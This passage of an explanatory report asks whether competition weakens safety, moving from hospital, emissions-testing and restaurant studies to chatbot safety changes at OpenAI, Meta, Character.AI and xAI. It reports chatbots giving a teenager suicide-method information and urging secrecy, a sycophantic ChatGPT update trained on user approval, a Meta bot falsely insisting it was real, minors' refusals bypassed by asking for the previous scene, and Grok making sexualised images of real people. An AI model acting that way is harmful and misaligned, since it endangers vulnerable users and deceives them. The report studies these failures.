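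After the reform, 10% lower market concentration was associated with a 2.46% lower death rate from heart attacks, or about one fewer death per 300 patients. Deaths from other causes also fell, though by less. Patients went home sooner, and hospitals spent no more. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016) reports the researchers' estimate that the lives saved in 2007 were worth almost $500 million.

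### Did patient choice save those lives?

It is unclear why competition for hip operations would help heart attack patients. Gaynor and colleagues treat heart attack deaths as a sign of how well the whole hospital works. Bevan and Skellern consider it equally plausible that managers would neglect emergency care to concentrate on the patients they were competing for, as managers seem to have done in the 1990s. Bevan and Skellern also found no significant relationship between a hospital's overall death rate and how much its hip and hernia patients benefited from surgery.

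A national program to improve heart care was running at the same time. The program is probably not the whole explanation, because deaths from other causes fell too, and the estimated benefit of competition grew when the researchers allowed for the program's effects.

Gravelle, Moscelli and colleagues (2014) raise a more serious objection in *Patient choice and the effects of hospital market structure on mortality*. A before-and-after comparison can show a benefit from competition even if hospitals with rivals never become safer than isolated ones. Suppose the death rate falls from 14% to 11% at a hospital with many rivals and from 12% to 11% at an isolated one. The comparison counts the extra two-point fall as a benefit of competition, although having rivals first raised the death rate and then made no difference to it.

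Gravelle and colleagues studied records of individual patients from 2002 to 2011 and found that hospitals with more rivals at first had higher death rates from heart attacks and hip fractures. The gap narrowed over the years, but it was already narrowing before 2006 and showed no clear break when patient choice began. Gaynor and colleagues had checked for an earlier trend, but only between 2001 and 2003. Their graphs show hospitals with more rivals doing better by 2007, so the two studies disagree about when the change started and where it ended.

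Fixed prices may explain the earlier start. The government introduced them for a few treatments in 2003 and extended them to almost all hospital care by 2006. Gravelle and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the change, along with other policies. The public website that showed each hospital's death rates is a less likely cause, because it opened only in 2007 and patients made little use of the available information. But nobody can fully separate the effects of fixed prices, patient choice, better information and extra money. The King's Fund's *Assessing and explaining the impact of New Labour's market reforms* (2011) adds greater freedom for successful hospitals and the entry of private providers to this list, since both were part of the same program.

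Fixed prices don't help every patient either. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the 2006 reform, public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer for them. They think the regulated prices were the likely reason. In theory, a fixed price gives a hospital a reason to attract patients by improving quality only if the price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient.

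The evidence that hospital competition cut hidden quality in the 1990s is stronger than the evidence that it saved lives after 2006. Bevan and Skellern describe the earlier findings as uncontroversial, while the later ones started a long dispute. In 2019, the Health Foundation's *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* was still challenging a claim by Britain's competition authority that hospital competition benefits patients.

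### When customers want a lenient inspector

Patients and doctors both want the patient to survive, but a driver who takes an old car for an emissions test wants it to pass, however much it pollutes.

New York State licenses private garages to carry out vehicle emissions tests and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each additional rival, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

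Garages have a financial reason to be lenient when they inspect cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer can spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

The researchers couldn't watch mechanics cheat, but several patterns point to cheating:

- Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not pass more of them when other garages were nearby.
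- Rivals had a clear effect on cars built before 2001 and almost none on newer ones. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before the test, and the rules made this trick easier with older cars.
- Rivals made no clear difference to the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

New garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones, but each nearby rival raised the pass rate much more at new garages than at established ones. The new garages couldn't attract customers with a low price, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer.

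Competition explains only part of the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from several places that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail inspection pass through fraud, so a lot of cheating would probably continue even without a nearby competitor.

As in the later hospital reform, the price was fixed and customers could switch. But drivers could see exactly what they were getting and wanted less safety, while the harm fell on everyone who breathed the exhaust. Telling drivers which garages were strict would only have helped them avoid those garages. Someone who wants a chatbot to make an intimate image of a classmate can shop around in the same way. A new company that can't charge less than a free rival may be tempted to win such users by refusing fewer requests.

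### Faults that diners can see

Diners may notice some of a restaurant's faults, such as a cockroach or lukewarm chicken, but not others, such as a badly built kitchen surface. Farronato and Zervas (2024), in *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, compared New York City's health inspections from 2010 to 2016 with customer reviews on Yelp.

A program was trained to predict 20 common violations from a restaurant's recent reviews and the hygiene grade on its door. Given one inspection that found a particular violation and one that didn't, the program told them apart 51% to 68% of the time, depending on the violation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reviews added 13 percentage points to its accuracy for hot food that wasn't hot enough and eight for cockroaches, but only two for kitchen surfaces that don't touch food.

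Both diners and restaurants responded to reviews. After a review suggested poor hygiene, popular restaurants were about 3% less likely to sell out, and the hygiene complaint itself caused roughly half of this drop. Restaurants with recent reviews, which make a restaurant easier to find on Yelp, committed about 7% fewer of the five types of violation that reviews revealed best, compared with other violations.

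The last result is less certain than the others. A direct comparison with the strictest controls found almost no difference. The 7% comes from a method that uses how often a restaurant's earlier reviewers post about other businesses to predict whether the restaurant has new reviews. Also, diners can't see one of the five violations, a supervisor's missing food safety certificate.

Farronato and Zervas measured the difference between two groups of violations, so they can't tell whether hidden hygiene got worse. The result would be the same whether a restaurant neglected its kitchen to clean the dining room or cleaned the dining room and left the kitchen as it was. They also didn't vary the number of competing restaurants. Their evidence is about which faults customers can punish, and it suggests that reviews of chatbots would improve speed and tone more than crisis safeguards.

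### What carries over to chatbots

Emergency care is the hospital service most like a crisis safeguard, because people rarely consider it when choosing a provider but can need it suddenly. The hospital reforms suggest that such a service gets worse when providers compete on something that draws effort away from it, as waiting times and prices apparently did in the 1990s. It may improve when they compete on something that requires the whole organization to work better.

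A free chatbot has a fixed price, like an English hospital after 2006. But the NHS paid a hospital for each extra patient, while a free user may cost a chatbot company more than they bring in through advertising and upgrades. Patients also had a family doctor to help them choose, whereas most people choose a chatbot without expert advice.

Chatbots also change much faster than hospitals. Gaynor and colleagues could compare the same hospitals four years apart, but a company can alter a chatbot's behavior in a week, so users may be judging it by a version that no longer exists. A company can quickly correct a dangerous fault once it learns of it, but it can weaken a safeguard just as quickly.

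The biggest difference is that nobody collects anything like a death rate for chatbots. Hospitals in the 1990s didn't have to answer publicly for their heart attack deaths, but they recorded them, so researchers could later work out what had happened. Chatbot companies may keep the conversations, but they seldom learn what happened to the user afterward. Competition may also be better for safety where someone counts the harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research finding that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower worker injury rates.

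Even with such a count, researchers couldn't repeat the hospital studies. Those studies compared places with many competing hospitals to places with few, but people in a village can use the same chatbots as people in London. Researchers would have to look at what each company changed over time and whether it was responding to a rival.

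## Did competition loosen ChatGPT's safety rules?

OpenAI publishes rules for how ChatGPT should behave and dates most changes to its models, so outsiders can track some safety properties over time and ask whether competition affected them. The best-known accusation, made in the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, is that the company rushed out a model ahead of Google and weakened its rules on suicide to keep users talking to ChatGPT.

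Four questions help test whether competition loosened a safety rule: whether users could see the change, whether there is evidence that rivals were a reason for it, whether the rule moved the way the economic models predict, and what reversed it. A fifth, harder question is whether a company with no rivals would have done the same. It might have, because it would also want people to use its product more.

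### The case of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, from the family's lawyers at Edelson PC in October 2025, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a suicide note. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that ChatGPT never ended a conversation. The company could see these warning signs, but his parents learned of ChatGPT's role only when they searched his devices after his death.

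Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered Adam crisis resources but often did not. OpenAI disputes the allegations in this and other families' lawsuits, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

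### One week of testing

The most direct allegation about competition concerns the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI planned to release it later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. According to press reports the lawyers cite, OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, and an employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes the family's claim that the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible".

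If the allegation is true, the company did what the models predict and cut testing time, which users couldn't see, in order to launch earlier, which they could see.

More time might not have exposed the weakness that matters in this case, though. The team that called the testing "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, while the lawyers' evidence on suicide concerns the kind of test used. They infer from OpenAI's later report on GPT-5 that testers had asked GPT-4o one harmful question at a time, and that it passed every test on self-harm instructions. When OpenAI retested the model in multi-turn conversations, its score fell to 73.5%. Another month of single questions would probably have left the score at 100%. The rush to beat Google could explain why the tests were short, but it explains the use of single questions less well.

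By August 2025, OpenAI was testing GPT-5 in longer conversations. There is no sign that a rival's safer product prompted the new tests.

In an April 2025 TED interview quoted in the complaint, Altman defended early release on other grounds, arguing that companies learn to build safe systems by deploying them and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low. A company without rivals could take the same view, and it could also have impatient investors. The Raine family accuses unnamed investors of pressing for an early launch to meet financial or competitive goals. But if Altman did choose May 13 because of Google's event, a company without rivals would have had no reason to pick that date.

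### How the rules on self-harm changed

The family also alleges that OpenAI weakened its written rules twice. The first time was in May 2024, when it published the first draft of its public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2024), five days before launching GPT-4o. The second was in February 2025, when it published a revised *Model Spec* (2025). The table compares both versions with the 2022 guidelines.

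| Version | Requests for self-harm content | People in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" | The family reads the same rule as covering them |
| May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Help them feel heard, point them to support, and do "not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | The same ban, plus advice to seek immediate help if the danger is imminent | The same approach in more detail, and "never change or quit the conversation" |

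Both versions of the Model Spec include a question about suicide methods as an example of what ChatGPT should refuse. The published February version is stricter than Edelson PC alleges. The firm claims that this version took suicide off the list of disallowed content and only told ChatGPT to take extra care, but OpenAI put the ban under its own heading, kept the words "must not" and gave it the highest level of authority, above any developer or user instruction.

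The lawyers also object to a rule against asking users about their intentions, because it would stop ChatGPT from finding out whether a request was about suicide. In the February version, that rule is in the section on illegal activity and covers only requests that nothing else forbids.

The rules for responding to people in distress changed more. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal isn't obviously asking for such material, so the old rule may never have been as absolute as the family claims. But from 2024, OpenAI explicitly instructed ChatGPT to stay in the conversation.

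OpenAI's examples suggest a reason for the rule to stay in the conversation. In one reply it marks as wrong, the assistant expresses discomfort with talking about suicide and changes the subject. A person who has just confided in a chatbot could take that as a rejection, so staying may be the safer rule in a short conversation. It is riskier in a long one, because the safeguards against harmful answers can weaken while the chatbot keeps the person talking. The family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm.

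It is unclear how much the wording affected Adam's conversations. The answers about methods that the family describes would have broken the ban in every version, so at least part of the failure was that the model didn't follow its rules. OpenAI wrote in the first Model Spec that it had not yet used the document in its current form, though parts of the document came from material the company had used in training. The publication date therefore doesn't show that the new wording shaped GPT-4o at launch, and some of the wording may be older. The lawyers point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the second revision. But that revision barely changed the instruction to stay, and one person's growing use could have many causes.

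OpenAI gave reasons for the changes that have nothing to do with rivals. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the February revision as a commitment to letting people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. In March 2026, OpenAI added that if it trained a model to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. According to TechYes, users and developers had also asked for a "grown-up mode", and OpenAI was exploring ways to allow some adult content.

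Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The company declined to comment on the specifics of the case but said it continuously refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

More than one of these explanations could be true. A company that responds to users' complaints about refusals will tend to loosen its rules whether or not it believes in intellectual freedom, and competition adds to the pressure because annoyed users can switch to a rival. The change in wording fits the models of competition and the other explanations equally well. Anyone can read the Model Spec, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT will behave in the third hour of a crisis.

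### Why OpenAI released a sycophantic update

OpenAI has explained one change, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in much more detail. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the release, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) then described what happened in training and testing.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to improve the use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they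 weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins once the users' share passes one third, even though the answers and their individual scores stay the same.

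OpenAI's usual tests of the model's behavior generally looked good before the release, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people with the new version had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' impressions against users' approval and released the update because users liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

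OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Users had complained about the flattery, and some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger.

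Users could see the update's effect but not the new reward signal that had contributed to it. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. If the effect had been subtle, users might not have complained, and the A/B tests would still have looked good.

In June 2025, OpenAI also reversed a change to another model, o4-mini, within a week, after automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Monitoring can catch faults that no user reports, but only those that a company has chosen to measure. After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even if users in A/B tests liked the model.

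The update made ChatGPT favor what users reward in the short run, as the training did in El and Zou's experiment. OpenAI doesn't mention a rival in either of its reports. A training error is enough to explain the sycophancy, but it doesn't explain why the company trusted users' approval over its testers' doubts. Either competition or an ordinary wish to grow could have made that approval more valuable to OpenAI.

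### Tighter rules for teenagers, fewer caveats for adults

Since then, OpenAI has changed its rules and models in both directions. The release notes record these changes, among others:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Training to recognize distress, and rules against reinforcing delusions or encouraging emotional reliance | Tighter |
| December 2025 | Extra rules for users aged 13 to 17, including refusing to help them conceal harm | Tighter |
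| January 2026 | Less thinking time in two settings, because users preferred faster answers | Faster, perhaps less careful |
| March 2026 | Fewer caveats and dead ends, following user feedback | Looser |
| March 2026 | Fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" | Less pressure to keep chatting |
| August 2026 | New guidance on suitable relationships between chatbots and teenagers | Tighter |

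The evidence of pressure from rivals is strongest for October 2025. According to The New York Times, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in a message that month that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Managers therefore saw a conflict between safety and growth, and they discussed it in terms of competition.

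The report doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed a safety rule as a result. In the same month, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. heise's *ChatGPT* says OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 responded as intended in 92% of conversations that suggested psychosis or mania, up from 27% before the update. OpenAI repeated that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, and heise notes that every extra message costs the company money. But even rare failures affect many people. The Decoder calculated from OpenAI's estimates that about 1.2 million people a week might show signs of suicidal intentions in their conversations.

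The changes of early 2026 look more like the pattern in the models. Users notice the wait for an answer, but they can't easily tell what the chatbot would have caught with more time to think. When OpenAI shortened the thinking time in January, it also reduced another setting by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4, more than three weeks later. By comparison, it began to withdraw the flattering update after three days. The mistake was surely less serious than that update, but it was also harder to notice.

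Removing caveats could be an improvement if they interrupted recipes, or a loss if they followed questions about chest pain. OpenAI didn't distinguish between these cases in its short note. The cut in teaser phrases two weeks later is evidence that the company doesn't always choose more engagement. Competition for satisfied users may also have favored that cut, if users found the phrases irritating.

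The cause of the tightening is also uncertain. OpenAI published its acknowledgment about long conversations on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued. But it had released GPT-5 earlier that month and, according to Fortune, claimed that the model was already less sycophantic and better at avoiding emotional reliance. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had been working with mental health and safety experts for more than two years. The lawsuit can't have started that work, though it may have sped it up. OpenAI doesn't say in any of these documents that it added a safeguard because it was losing users to a safer rival.

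Teenagers got the most visible protections. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, recalls that in 2025 researchers posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds got detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury from ChatGPT, usually after it gave a warning. The teen version, launched in August 2026, restricts material on suicide and self-harm as well as romantic or sexual chats. According to NBC Palm Springs, it also suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and families can set "Quiet Hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable.

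Parents can see a break reminder or a quiet hour, but they cannot see whether an alert will arrive when their child is in danger. A company that wants to reassure parents therefore has a stronger market incentive to add the features they can see. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests found serious gaps in the alerts. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that child safety experts think OpenAI must prove that it can be trusted.

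To tighten the rules only for minors, OpenAI has to tell them apart from adults. Its age prediction system uses the topics people discuss, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and how old their accounts are, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese report on a support page that OpenAI updated in October 2026. The system can treat a user as a teenager whatever birth date they gave, but adults can get the restrictions removed with a live selfie or an identity document. This makes it easier to protect teenagers, because fewer adults are left with restrictions they dislike. It does not protect adults in a crisis, because they get the looser rules.

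### Would a company without rivals have done the same?

A monopolist could easily have released the sycophantic update. It would still have wanted people to return, and it could still have trained on their ratings without testing for flattery. A monopolist might have been more willing to disregard a favorable A/B test, because fewer users would have left while it waited. But it would also have had less to fear from disappointing them.

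A monopolist has less reason to give way to complaints about refusals, because users with no other chatbot may put up with being refused. But some users would go back to a search engine or stop asking, and the company would lose their conversations and perhaps their subscriptions. It might also loosen its rules because it believes adults should decide for themselves.

Whether competition explains changes that keep people talking to ChatGPT depends on where the extra time comes from. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a monopolist makes its service more addictive only if people can still increase their total use. Edelson PC alleges that by March 2025 Adam Raine was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, often past two in the morning. Chatbot use at that hour mainly replaces sleep, so if this pattern is typical of heavy users, OpenAI would have had a reason to encourage longer use even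 without rival chatbots.

OpenAI's internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. Competition would be the more likely cause if the company loosened its rules soon after rivals released new models, or if managers justified the changes by pointing to users who had switched to another chatbot. If the changes came just as often when rivals had released nothing new, and managers looked only at ratings and return visits, the company's wish to grow would be enough to explain them.

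## What happened to safety rules at Meta, Character.AI and xAI?

Some of Meta's internal messages became public in January 2026, after New Mexico's attorney general sued the company and obtained them for the trial. They record what Meta's safety staff and managers told each other while deciding on a rule for companion chatbots, which companies design for an ongoing personal or romantic relationship with the user. Similar evidence is missing for OpenAI. Character.AI, a startup, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also offered companion chatbots. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta, Character.AI and xAI each withdrew a feature that had attracted users.

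### Meta's romantic chatbots

Meta offers an assistant called Meta AI in its apps Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, along with chatbot characters made mostly by users. At first Meta strictly limited sexual conversation, which suited a company that sells advertising and has users of all ages.

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children* (2025) traces the change to a 2023 hacker conference, where contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was far less likely to do so than its rivals', but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

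According to the unraveling argument, a company that does best in a public safety test should advertise the result. Meta's managers seem to have taken their result as a warning that their product was dull. They may have been right about the market, since few people choose a chatbot because it is cautious.

Meta went ahead with the exemption despite staff warnings that it would let underage users have sexual conversations with chatbots, and let adults have such conversations with characters that posed as minors. In late 2024, after senior executives joined the lobbying, Zuckerberg agreed to block accounts registered to teenagers from accessing user-made characters, but Meta AI stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

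Adult users could see that Meta's chatbots would flirt, and many wanted them to. Meta's staff had tried to steer people toward planning vacations and doing homework, but people still used the characters mainly for companionship. Parents saw much less of this, and Meta's guide for them described its AI tools as "available to everyone" without mentioning romantic role-play.

When the Journal's reporters tested the chatbots in early 2025, Meta AI often refused suggestive requests from users who gave their age as under 18, but the reporters could regularly get past the refusal by asking the chatbot to go back to the previous scene. A parent who tried a single question would probably have been reassured, as would someone who tested ChatGPT with one worrying message.

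### What Meta changed, and when

In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, the rules that staff and contractors used when training its chatbots. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, from Global News, reports that the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, which was more than 200 pages long. After Reuters asked about the passages that allowed these conversations, Meta called them erroneous and removed them.

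Each of Meta's main changes followed pressure from outside:

| Date | Pressure on Meta | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The Wall Street Journal shared its test results | Stopped Meta AI's sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors and sharply limited explicit audio in celebrities' voices |
| August 2025 | Reuters asked about the standards, and senators then protested | Deleted the passages on romance with children, then moved to block romantic and self-harm conversations with teenagers |
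| October 2025 | Criticism continued | Announced that parents would be able to turn off AI characters, but not Meta AI |
| January 2026 | The New Mexico trial was weeks away | Removed teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready |

The senators protested quickly. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Meta to preserve its records and complained that it had retracted the rules only after they came to light. Senator Edward Markey urged the company, as he had before, to keep minors away from its chatbots entirely. The Decoder (2025) reported the block on romantic and self-harm conversations. Fortune (2025) reported the parental controls, which would give parents "insights" into their children's conversations with AI characters but not access to the conversations themselves.

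Meta did not remove the characters for teenagers until January 2026. By then it had reason to expect further embarrassment, because New Mexico had won access to its chatbot records at a hearing on November 7, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

Meta's changes mostly concerned children. It kept the rules that let its chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults. In one example from the standards, a chatbot was allowed to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because no policy required information to be accurate. Someone who reads that answer may not know that it is wrong.

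Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, describes what the rules for adults could lead to. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had weakened after a stroke, exchanged romantic messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". It repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell on his way to catch a train there and died three days later.

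Meta put a notice at the top of the conversation saying that AI generated the messages, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, beside the blue check mark Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Wongbandue asked several times whether the character was real and received a false answer. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found the character still proposing in-person dates.

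### Was Meta responding to rivals?

The Journal's account of the hacker conference is direct evidence that Meta compared its chatbot with rivals' before it loosened the rules. The Journal also reports that, according to employees, Zuckerberg said "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this" in autumn 2024, when he was pressing managers to make the chatbots more humanlike. He seems to have feared missing out on a new market more than losing existing chatbot users.

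In the Reuters investigation, two people said Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. This supports the Journal's account but doesn't confirm it independently, because Jeff Horwitz reported both stories and the sources may overlap.

The court records show a different reason. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes notes of a meeting in February 2024. According to the notes, Zuckerberg wanted the company to present its policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship" and to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. Nobody mentions a rival in the messages Reuters quotes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted these products to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers, and predicted a backlash.

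That report's headline is harsher than some of its evidence. According to another message from February 2024, Zuckerberg thought that explicit conversations should be off limits to at least younger teenagers, and that adults shouldn't have romances with underage characters. Meta points to this message in its defense. But in March, an employee wrote that safety staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. These accounts of Zuckerberg's views and decisions are secondhand, because the filing included no messages written by him.

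New Mexico won its case against Meta in March 2026. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered the company to pay $375 million, or $5,000 per violation (Fortune, 2026). The suit was mainly about child safety on Facebook and Instagram and what Meta had told the public about it, so the verdict was not a judgment on the chatbot rules.

### Why Character.AI's founders left Google

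Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a conversational chatbot at Google and left in 2021 because the company would not release it. Shazeer later blamed that refusal on the "brand risk" that large companies face. In Klein and Leffler's terms, Google had large future profits to lose in a scandal and a startup had almost none, so the founders could compete by offering the kind of chatbot Google had held back.

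This is clear evidence that rivalry shaped the product, but not that Character.AI ever relaxed a safety rule to match a competitor. Google's caution also had limits, since in August 2024 it rehired both founders and licensed Character.AI's technology in a deal that press reports valued at about $2.7 billion.

Character.AI's users talk to characters that other users created, some based on figures from films and television. The company told users that the characters weren't real people. Users could see that a character was affectionate and always available, which was much of its appeal, but neither they nor their parents could easily judge how months of such conversations might affect a lonely teenager.

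Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after long conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company announced new safety measures on the day the lawsuit became public. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers.

More families followed. In August 2025, a Character.AI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had imposed safeguards on its characters' interactions with children. Two months later, the company decided those safeguards were not enough. It announced on October 29 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. States were also beginning to pass laws on companion chatbots.

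The ban went further than anything Meta or OpenAI had done for teenagers by then. It ended long conversations with teenagers instead of trying to make them safe, at least for users whose age the company got right. The company did not say it was losing users to a safer rival, and if anything, it risked losing teenagers to apps that still let them chat.

A judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury would decide whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

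### Did the lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) focused more on the lawsuits.

The accounts point mainly to another cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects figures from the chief executive's statement to the court, as the news site 404 Media reported them:

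| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing costs, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | 5.3 |

Even if Character.AI had matched its best month's revenue in every month of 2026, computing and salaries alone would have exceeded its revenue by about $4 million a month. In August, it was actually losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports the company's view that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

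The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability drives unsafe chatbots out of the market. Larger companies can survive losses that Character.AI couldn't, because they have other income or investors who keep funding them.

A company that is running out of money may also care less about its reputation. Character.AI cut costs by renting cheaper computing power and adapting models that others had published instead of developing its own. It also added new ways to earn money from use, with advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. But it tightened its rules for minors during the same period. The threat of lawsuits and regulation may have mattered more than its reputation with users.

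State attorneys general used the bankruptcy to press for further protections, telling the court on October 14 that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform. The price was more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part is $24.7 million for a platform with 21 million accounts, or a little over a dollar per account. A company worth so little may be unable to pay for the harm it has caused.

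The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. Adults will keep their characters and chat histories, so some may hardly notice the change of owner. The buyer has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards, but adults will be no better able to check them than before. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

### Grok's companions and the image scandal

xAI made permissiveness a selling point. In July 2025, it added animated companions to its chatbot, Grok. The best known, Ani, flirted with users and undressed to her underwear as they spent more time with her. A month later, xAI launched a tool that made images and short videos, with a setting it called "spicy". Reporters soon found that the tool would produce topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift. Grok is also built into X, Musk's social network, where users can call on it in public.

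In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit any picture on the site with Grok. Many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own photo.

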